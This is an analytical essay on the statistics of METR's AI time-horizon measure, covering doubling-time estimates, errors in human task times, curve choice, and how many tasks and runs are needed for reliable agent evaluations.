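When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the best agent had a horizon of about an hour, up from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Horizons had doubled every seven months over that period, and later models improved faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling times. On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old one.

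By February 2026, few tasks in the suite were still too hard for the best agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the time a human would need for them was often guessed rather than measured.

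Kinniment and colleagues responded in November with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 27-hour horizons and the 3.6-month doubling time come from the tasks whose answers a program can check. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old pace of seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between METR's January estimates for growth since 2023 and since 2024. The November report therefore confirms the speed-up METR had already measured but shows no further one.

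On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They do less well on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on this kind of work too, but it is hard to put on the same chart because the time-horizon calculation needs a pass or a fail for every run.

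This limits what we can conclude from the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, where a program can check a model's answers and reward correct ones during training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The 3.6-month doubling time is good evidence of fast progress in software, but much weaker evidence of it in management or in choosing what to research.

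### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but many of the times are estimates. In the January 2026 suite, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the rest. Estimates are less common among the shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks across the whole suite have estimated times.

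Alexander Barry measured how far off the task times are likely to be in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. He compared the times of different people who had completed the same task, and compared estimated times with measured ones where METR had both. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

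Random errors of this size can make horizons too long. If few tasks in the suite truly take 20 hours or more, a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter one that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated. The longest tasks are therefore easier than their listed times suggest, and an agent that completes them gets too long a horizon. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, since when Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, some simulations left the horizon unchanged and others raised it by 150%.

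Leaving out failed human attempts biases the horizon in the opposite direction. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably have taken that person longer, but METR's average includes only the people who finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa had already acknowledged that this would lengthen the measured times. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

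Barry's central estimate is that correcting for noise would lower the best agents' horizons by about 30%. Adding ErnestScribbler's correction would leave them between 10% lower and 3% higher than METR's published figures. The two corrections nearly cancel partly by luck, and they may not combine so neatly. Still, the noise alone is not enough to conclude that METR's horizons are too long.

A systematic error would matter more. For example, METR's contractors might all be slower than the typical skilled professional, or its estimators might consistently guess too high. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a published horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Timing more attempts by the same kind of contractor wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because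 it comes from who is timed.

### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve can distort a horizon even if all the human times are correct. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A single failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts against the fit as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. Reducing that penalty flattens the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

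Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the agent strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when an agent does better, so at least a quarter of the 12 hours seems to come from the choice of curve.

Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Some used curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, including the family of curves behind Ord's revised model. Others assumed no particular shape and averaged the results of tasks of similar length. The table shows the size of the main effects for recent models.

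| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Human times capped at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower | Smaller change |
| Correction for noise in human times | About 30% lower (range 0% to 60%) | About 20% higher (range 0% to 50%) |
| Only tasks METR has kept private, Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | Lower for most recent models |

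The last row has more to do with the choice of tasks than with statistics. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on the five RE-Bench tasks. These tasks are public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate, since the model is especially good at optimisation problems. Still, they show that a few tasks can add several hours to a horizon. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice about the analysis.

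Until March 2026, METR's software mistakenly included an extra term that flattened every curve. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The 80% horizon is especially sensitive to the shape of the curve, because METR doesn't estimate it separately. The formula has only two adjustable numbers per agent, so results on very long tasks also affect the 80% horizon. Kwa notes that an agent's 80% horizon can get shorter when it improves at tasks it usually fails, because the curve becomes flatter. Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with about a fifth in 2025. If the models with a 50% horizon of 27 hours have a similarly flat curve, their 80% horizon is about 2.6 hours, whereas the ratios in the 2025 paper would give 4.5 to 6.8 hours. The earlier estimate of 7 to 9 hours, based on the half-life model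 and the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would then be much too high. A horizon of 2.6 hours is about 13 times the 12 minutes that Naam's comparison implies for OpenAI's internal work, roughly the same as the gap at 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a different part of METR's formula, the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. They instead estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI from which of 26 models failed it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily for most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so models that could do a two-minute task could usually do a half-hour one too.

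A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though the two look identical on METR's chart. To check whether the flexible curve was only fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some task families and predicted results on others. It did better than the standard approach on all twelve of their measures. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the correction changes the chart's earlier points more than its recent ones.

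Kwa had recommended a flexible curve of this kind in January for anyone with a large enough benchmark. METR kept the simpler logistic curve, partly because it had too few tasks to fit more parameters. Barry fit flexible curves separately for each model, and they did no better than the logistic. Nguyen and Fithian succeeded by using one shape for all models, so every result helps determine that shape.

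This finding could also apply to longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If difficulty again barely rises between 30 and 120 hours, for example, a model could quadruple its horizon with very little improvement. If difficulty rises steeply, real progress would look like a stall. METR can check for this only by testing several models of different strengths on many tasks in that range.

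### Equal length, unequal difficulty

In a February 2026 LessWrong post, Jonas Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian list the post among the statistical critiques of METR.

For example, suppose that at every length, three quarters of tasks are as hard for an agent as their length suggests, and the other quarter are as hard as tasks 64 times longer. On the ordinary tasks, the agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1, so it reaches 80% success at 6.1 hours. Across all tasks, its average success rate reaches 80% only at 35 minutes, because even at one hour it fails most of the hard quarter. Quoting 6.1 hours as the agent's 80% horizon would overstate it by about ten times. The 50% horizon would change much less, from 16 hours to 10, because the agent can still reach 50% by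 doing well on the ordinary tasks.

METR doesn't appear to make this mistake. It fits the curve to results on every task, including the unexpectedly hard ones, so its estimate should be close to the 35 minutes. Barry's reanalysis supports this. One of the alternative methods fits only the results of tasks of similar length, with no overall curve, and it implies an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with 70 from the standard method. Nguyen and Fithian's main model explicitly allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, and for the strongest models it also produces nearly the same curve as METR's method.

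Moss's argument is stronger when the 80% horizon is applied outside METR's suite, because real work probably contains more tasks that are far harder than they look, including some that are impossible. In OpenAI's internal figures, the fitted 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. The example also shows why an 80% average can mislead a customer. At 35 minutes the agent succeeds at 99% of ordinary tasks and 23% of hard ones, so customers with mostly hard tasks would find it nearly useless.

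### Level and trend

Most of these errors affect all agents in a similar way, so they have little effect on the growth rate. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the whole line on METR's chart is too high but its slope is correct. Correcting this would delay any forecast from the line by a fixed amount. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is a little over four months for a factor of 2.3, and only a year even for a factor of ten.

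An error in the growth rate has larger consequences. The 2025 paper extrapolated its trend and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach 167 hours in about September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months.

The reanalyses mostly support METR on the trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. Nguyen and Fithian, for all their changes to the curve, do not dispute that growth has been exponential. METR's switch to a new suite in January 2026 was a further test. It raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, yet the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. (METR reused the old figures for models from before 2023, which made a large change less likely.)

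The recent growth rate is less certain, because an error that grows with task length would change it. Kwa relays this concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, who noted that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months apart, the measured horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, a doubling every 3.7 months. If, for illustration, METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for tasks of several hours, the corrected horizon would have risen only to 160 minutes. That is a doubling every 6.4 months, which would remove most of the speed-up over the old seven-month trend. The same error would matter less over the whole period from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3, when horizons doubled almost twelve times, because removing one of those doublings lengthens the doubling time by only 9%.

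This kind of error may have occurred on another benchmark. When METR applied its method to the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. The human times were estimates for someone who already knew the code. METR suspects they understate how long a contractor would need, especially for the easier repairs, which would make growth look too fast.

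ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in METR's data that would work in the opposite direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than if the same people had done all the tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. Only METR has the data to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

The 2026 figures also show why it is unwise to rely on a single model's horizon. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced about 68 hours by November, but the reported figure was 27. Either the 12 hours was too high, as Barry's corrections suggest, or the new tasks are harder for their length, or growth slowed. The best public model in the November report may also have come out some months earlier. In January, Cotra extrapolated the trend and gave a median forecast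 of 24 hours for the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra wrote that these forecasts "already feel much too conservative". With a month of the year left, and allowing for the change of tasks, the January forecast looks about right.

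## How many different tasks does a claim need?

Testers try an agent on a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, but most claims are about a much larger set, such as all software jobs that take a person two hours. A different selection of tasks from that set would have produced a different score. How far the test score is from the agent's score on the full set depends mainly on how many different tasks the test contains and how well they represent that set. The number of runs per task matters much less, although adding runs is usually easier than adding tasks.

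### Why extra runs cannot replace extra tasks

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) calculate the error in an average score when an agent makes N runs at each of M tasks. The agent's true probability of success on a task, p, is the share of runs it would pass if it repeated the task forever. After N runs, the observed pass rate usually differs from p by chance. The average squared difference, or variance, is p(1 − p)/N. The average of p(1 − p) over all tasks is the within-task variance, W.

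The choice of tasks adds a second error. An agent's p is high on some tasks and low on others, and the variance of p from task to task is the between-task variance, B. Even a tester who knew every p exactly would get a different average from a different set of tasks. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and averaging over M independently chosen tasks divides the sum by M:

variance of the average score = (B + W/N) / M

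The square root of this variance is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the whole test many times with new tasks, about 95% of these intervals would contain the agent's true average. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance, while adding runs reduces only W/N.

According to METR, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved about another third. Suppose it solved each of the rest 50% of the time. Its average score is then 50%, B is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0²)/3, or 0.167, and W is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 0.083.

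| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | ±18 points |
| 30 | 6 | 180 | ±15 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±14.6 points |
| 45 | 1 | 45 | ±14.6 points |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | ±13 points |
| 385 | 1 | 385 | ±5 points |

Sixty runs spread over 60 tasks give a more precise score than 180 runs spread over 30 tasks. Running 45 tasks once each gives as precise a score as running 30 tasks an unlimited number of times. To claim a success rate to within five percentage points, a tester would need about 385 tasks with one run each, or about 257 tasks with unlimited runs.

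With one run per task, B + W equals s(1 − s), where s is the average score, so readers can work out the margin of a published score. The top score on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, 44%, has a margin of about ±9 points if it comes from one run of each of the 108 workflows. A score of 77.9% on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified has a margin of ±3.6 points.

Repeating the same tasks is enough when the claim covers only the tasks in the test. If an accountant wants an agent to produce the same 30 reports every month, and the test consists of those reports, B drops out of the formula. With GPT-5's mix of results, the margin would be about ±10 points after one run at each report and ±4 after six. Further runs would bring it as close to zero as the accountant liked. A company that sells the agent to other accountants has to keep B, because those accountants need different reports.

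Testers can also underestimate the standard error by counting every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with each task's success probability drawn at random between 0 and 100%. The average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as 400 different tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. More runs per task would shrink the incorrect figure further, even though the test would still have only 20 tasks.

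The same problem arises with groups of tasks. ThinkingBox, the Microsoft test of business agents, has 507 tasks in five scenarios: booking, car insurance, consulting, retail and bank support. Milletarì and Kundu report that the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored between 46% and 64% in the five scenarios, with an average of 52%. If the claim is about those five kinds of business, the margin on the average is about ±3 points. If it is about business work in general, the sample is only five scenarios, and the spread between them gives a margin of about ±9 points. For a single company in another line of business, the likely range is about ±22 points.

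### How many long tasks METR has

Most of the 228 tasks in METR's suite do little to narrow the estimate of a strong agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, because such an agent passes nearly all the tasks that take a person a few minutes.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original suite. The best agents' horizons had been in that range for most of the year. Only six of those 14 tasks took more than two hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but none of the six longer ones, and its horizon came out at 59 minutes. One of METR's original authors disagreed with some of the critique but replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate time horizons.

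If an agent's horizon depended on 14 tasks of about the right length, with six runs each and GPT-5's mix of results, the variance formula gives a margin of ±22 percentage points on its success rate at that length. On a curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, that puts the horizon between a third of the estimate and three times it. With 31 tasks, the margin falls to ±15 points, and the horizon could be off by a factor of two in either direction. These estimates are rough because METR's calculation uses tasks of every length, but Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, also put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction.

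In January, METR enlarged its task suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This was a practical test of extra coverage, and the table compares the 95% intervals METR published before and after.

| Agent | Interval, 170 tasks | Top ÷ bottom | Interval, 228 tasks | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 to 94 minutes | 3.4 | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
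| o3 | 48 to 165 minutes | 3.4 | 74 to 201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68 to 281 minutes | 4.1 | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 11.5 | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The other intervals changed much less, and GPT-5's didn't narrow at all relative to its estimate. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon of the four, so its estimate stood to benefit most from additional long tasks.

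METR also has evidence that more runs would help little. When it moved its tests to new software, it reran five agents on the original 170 tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on the old system and 270 on the new one, a difference of 7%, while both intervals ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. None of the five horizons changed by much more than a third, and some of that change came from the new software. Most of the uncertainty in METR's intervals therefore comes from the choice of tasks. The intervals are also slightly too narrow, since ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in the human times widens them by 14%.

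### When an agent solves almost everything

The benefit of the extra tasks lasted about three weeks. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range. In May it posted its notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On an ordinary benchmark, scores bunch together near the maximum when agents can solve nearly every task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, an exam-style test on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so much higher scores are impossible without cheating. A time horizon has no maximum, so as agents approach the limit of what METR's suite can measure, the confidence interval widens upwards instead.

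Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are six tasks of about 24 hours each, and an agent passes all six. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 24-hour horizon would pass all six only 1.6% of the time, so we can be fairly sure that the horizon is longer. An agent with a 64-hour horizon would do it 12% of the time, one with a 640-hour horizon 71%, and one with a 6,400-hour horizon 95%. The result is compatible with any long horizon, so to set an upper limit, the tester needs tasks that the agent usually fails.

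A few failures are not enough either, because each random sample METR draws to calculate its intervals repeats some tasks and leaves out others. If an agent fails only three of 228 tasks, about 5% of the samples will contain none of the three. (This ignores METR's grouping of tasks into families.) In those samples the agent passes everything, so its horizon has no upper limit. A 95% interval leaves out only the highest 2.5% of horizons, so its top is infinite too.

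Opus 4.6 was close to this point. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and the agent solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. The upper limit therefore depended heavily on the few long tasks that it never solved. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the agent's measured horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours seems to predate METR's March correction, which brought the estimate down to about 12.)

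An unsolved task is evidence of the limits of agents' ability only if the task is fair. If a scoring program rejects correct answers, every agent fails, which limits the measured horizon regardless of ability. In January METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Because so few long tasks remain unsolved, a single faulty one could noticeably lower the best agents' measured horizons.

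### Why METR doesn't just add longer tasks

Some critics have asked why METR, which has the money, did not add more tasks that take between 16 hours and five days. METR staff agree that the shortage is a problem, but say long tasks are hard to make, and not only because of the expense. They spent several researcher-years timing people on the existing tasks and still don't have a complete set of times. Lee points out that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to attempt a task that lasts several weeks.

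METR's staff give MirrorCode, a suite METR built with Epoch AI, as an example of what can go wrong. In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of 16,000 lines, which Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. But the tasks were less representative of the kind already in METR's suite, and agents could solve some of them before MirrorCode was finished. If METR had combined these tasks with its own, horizons might have jumped even if the agents had not improved, because the new tasks were easier for their length.

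Long tasks that can't be split into independent pieces may also be scarce. METR wants tasks of this kind, but Cotra argues that projects become easier to split as they get longer. Debugging one failing test is a job for one person, while a month of work on an online shop could be divided among several. If Cotra is right, a suite of unsplittable 200-hour tasks would have to rely on unusual work, such as a mathematician's long effort to prove one conjecture, and its results would apply to little else.

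In March, Cotra doubted that METR could make enough similar new software tasks to keep up with agents until the end of 2026. METR added much longer tasks in November, as Newsroom America reports. But measuring an agent with a 100-hour horizon will require tasks of 200 or 400 hours that the agent mostly fails.

### Related tasks and unrepresentative ones

The variance formula assumes that testers choose each task independently, but many tasks in a suite resemble one another. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, or about three per family. An agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so the second and third tasks add less information than the first.

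The simple formula gives too narrow an interval when tasks are related. If each family has m tasks, and the agent's success probabilities within a family have a correlation of r, the between-task part of the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose the 30 tasks in the GPT-5 example came from ten families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure). The factor is then 2, and the margin at six runs per task grows from ±15 points to ±21. If the tasks in each family were perfectly correlated, the 30 would count as only ten unrelated tasks. METR accounts for related tasks by drawing whole families at random when it calculates its intervals.

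In *DeltaScience* (2026), a suite of 65 scientific research tasks, all 11 tasks in the "tool use and planning" category ask the agent to plan the synthesis of a molecule with specialised chemistry software. Three of the 11 agents tested scored zero on all of them because their scaffolds could not operate the software. For those three agents, the 11 tasks gave about as much information as one task would have.

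Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on all six METR tasks of two to four hours may have a similar explanation. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons, though this is a guess. An agent with a true success rate of 40% would fail all six tasks only about 5% of the time if the tasks were unrelated, but much more often if they all required the same missing skill.

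A suite can also have many unrelated tasks and still be unrepresentative. Suppose an agent passes 60% of security contests and 30% of other work, and that contests make up half of a suite but only 5% of the job a customer has in mind. The agent would score about 45% on the suite but succeed at about 32% of the customer's tasks. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 45% without bringing the estimate closer to 32%. Milletarì and Kundu say that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix either.

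METR doesn't draw its tasks at random from a defined body of work, and nobody has ever listed one. It says it updated the suite in January without rigid selection criteria, and that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Kwa says METR mostly makes tasks that agents can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. This keeps the suite useful, but it depends on guessing what agents will learn next, and Kwa accepts that choosing tasks this way could introduce a bias.

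Training can make an initially fair suite unrepresentative. METR's paper on the HCAST tasks describes each task's topic. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of the tasks in the range that mattered in 2025 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could buy or generate similar exercises for training and raise its model's horizon faster than the model's general ability. The critique does not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, because developers have commercial reasons to train on such work anyway. Kwa thinks the problem is hard to avoid, since developers can train a model on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

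### Claims of very high reliability

Customers often need an agent that almost never fails, and showing that an agent is this reliable takes far more tasks than measuring its 50% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. METR's entire suite has 228 tasks. If the tasks in each band were four times as long as those in the band before, covering lengths from one second to 30 hours would take about eight bands, or 2,400 tasks.

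A short calculation also gives 300. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 different tasks in a row 0.99^300, or about 5%, of the time. If an agent passes all 300, we can therefore be about 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. But 300 is a minimum, because an agent with a true rate of 99.5% would pass them all only 22% of the time, so the test would often fail to show that a good agent meets the 99% standard.

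Running each of 30 tasks ten times would also produce 300 results, but they would not support the claim. Suppose the agent always fails at a kind of work that makes up 1% of the real work, such as invoices in a currency it mishandles. A random sample of 30 tasks would have a 74% chance of including none of this work, and repeating those tasks would then never reveal the problem. With 300 different tasks, the chance would fall to 5%.

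The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. Kwa points out that if 2% of the tasks in a suite are broken, the best possible score is 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR adds that tasks for measuring a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them reliably. A trial of 50 tasks is too small to support a vendor's claim of 99% reliability, because even an agent that passed all 50 could have a true success rate as low as 94%.

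### What 65 tasks can settle

*DeltaScience* shows how precisely a small, carefully run suite can measure agents. It tested 11 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each of the 65 tasks, for 3,575 runs in total. Each task has a score from 0 to 100 for the quality of the result, and a separate pass mark. The top combination, GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, averaged 61.3, with a 95% interval from 51.3 to 70.6.

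That interval is almost 20 points wide despite 325 runs by the leader alone. As the variance formula predicts, the extra runs helped little because the leader's results rarely varied between runs on the same task. We can work out from the published pass rates that it passed 32 tasks in all five runs, failed 26 in all five, and had mixed results on only seven. One run per task would have given its pass rate a margin of about ±12 points. Five runs reduced this to about ±11.5, and unlimited runs would leave it above ±11. To reduce it to ±5, the suite would need about 240 similar tasks.

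Yet the same data separate 45 of the 55 pairs of agents. Every agent attempts the same tasks, so a hard task tends to lower all their scores, and its effect mostly cancels out when we compare them. This removes a lot of noise, because differences in task difficulty account for 52% of the variation in scores. For example, the model HY4 averaged 38.3 (interval 30.0 to 46.9) in one scaffold and 27.3 (interval 20.5 to 34.8) in another. These intervals overlap, but the 11-point difference has an interval of 6.7 to 15.4, which is clearly above zero.

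A claim that one agent beats another can need far fewer tasks than a claim about how often either will succeed. METR's intervals for each agent's time horizon can mislead readers who use them to compare agents. Kwa notes that the same tasks tend to be hard for different agents, so the error in a comparison of two horizons is smaller than the separate intervals suggest, though still large enough that a 10% lead is weak evidence that one agent is better.

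Both kinds of claim become weaker when testers divide a suite by subject. In *DeltaScience*, Earth science has one task and engineering has six. Chemistry has 24, but the gap between the two leading agents there is 4.3 points, with an interval from -7.4 to 15.7. *DeltaScience* also reports that Qwen4-Max overtakes both GPT-6.2 agents on the 11 tasks for tool use and planning, scoring 41.8 against 36.4 and 34.5. If scores on those tasks vary as much as the leader's do across the whole suite, each of the three scores has a margin of error of more than 20 points. Comparing the agents task by task would be more precise, but all 11 tasks are about planning chemical syntheses, so even a clear win would be evidence about that subject and not about planning in general.

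## How many times must each task be run?

Rerunning the same tasks makes one agent's score only slightly more precise as an estimate of how it would do on new tasks. Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task, and for telling two agents apart. The number of runs needed depends on how much an agent's results vary from run to run, which differs widely between agents.

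### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers when they do arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher. The order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together and changes with the server's load. Willison (2025) quotes research by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that these changes in batch size are the main reason identical prompts get different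 answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics chips also affect the output, and that more precise arithmetic greatly reduces the variation. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), specialised software can make outputs identical, though this has drawbacks. People who use a company's model over the internet can't control any of these factors.

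A small difference matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the model rereads its own earlier text at every step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 in which an agent had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists split into pages. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but then the agent planned to "search for" the relevant code in one run and to "check" it in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

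### How much results vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two scaffolds, each at temperature 0 and at the temperature recommended for the model. They ran each of these 12 combinations on all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A published gain of two or three points could therefore come from chance alone if each agent attempted each task only once.

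Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the point at which runs diverged but did not reduce the spread. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median first difference between runs moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a run. The same change lowered the model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to make results repeatable may end up testing a worse agent than customers would use, with results that are no more repeatable.

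How many repeats of the suite does it take to detect a small gain? A test can miss a real difference, so testers choose its statistical power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. The usual choice is 80%, with a 5% risk of declaring two equal agents different. If an agent's score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of σ, and the true difference between two agents is Δ, each agent needs

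repeats = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% risk) and 0.84 (for the 80% power). The median standard deviation Bjarnason and colleagues observed was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 repeats per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Each repeat covers all 500 tasks, so 36 repeats means 18,000 runs per agent.

This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine repeats can show that one agent is better at those 500 repairs, but not that it is better at repairing software in general. The repairs are much shorter than the tasks in most claims about long work. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results on longer tasks to vary more between runs, because more steps follow the point where two runs first diverge, but they didn't test this. Their scaffolds also never shortened the agent's history, whereas products built for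 day-long runs do.

Total scores hide some of the variation between runs, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *ReFold* (2026), which tests ways of shortening an agent's history, ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks. One configuration solved 37 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second, but it failed three tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed. In six of the seven configurations, the total changed by only one to three tasks, while two to seven tasks went from solved to failed and two to seven went from failed to solved. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that use websites.

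These flips let us estimate the within-task variance, W, from only two runs per task. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). W is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, so it is half the share of tasks on which two runs disagree. In *ReFold*'s seven pairs, 63 of 350 results disagreed, or 18%, so W is about 0.09. The largest possible value is 0.25, which occurs when an agent passes every task with probability 0.5.

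Some agents vary far less from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. The agent passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. The table compares these results with the other cases.

| Agent and tasks | Evidence | Within-task variance W |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in its training scaffold, 500 software repairs | Standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeats | 0.11 |
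| Seven configurations in *ReFold*, 50 tasks | 18% disagreement between two runs | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon (illustrative mix from METR's description) | A third of tasks passed half the time | 0.083 |
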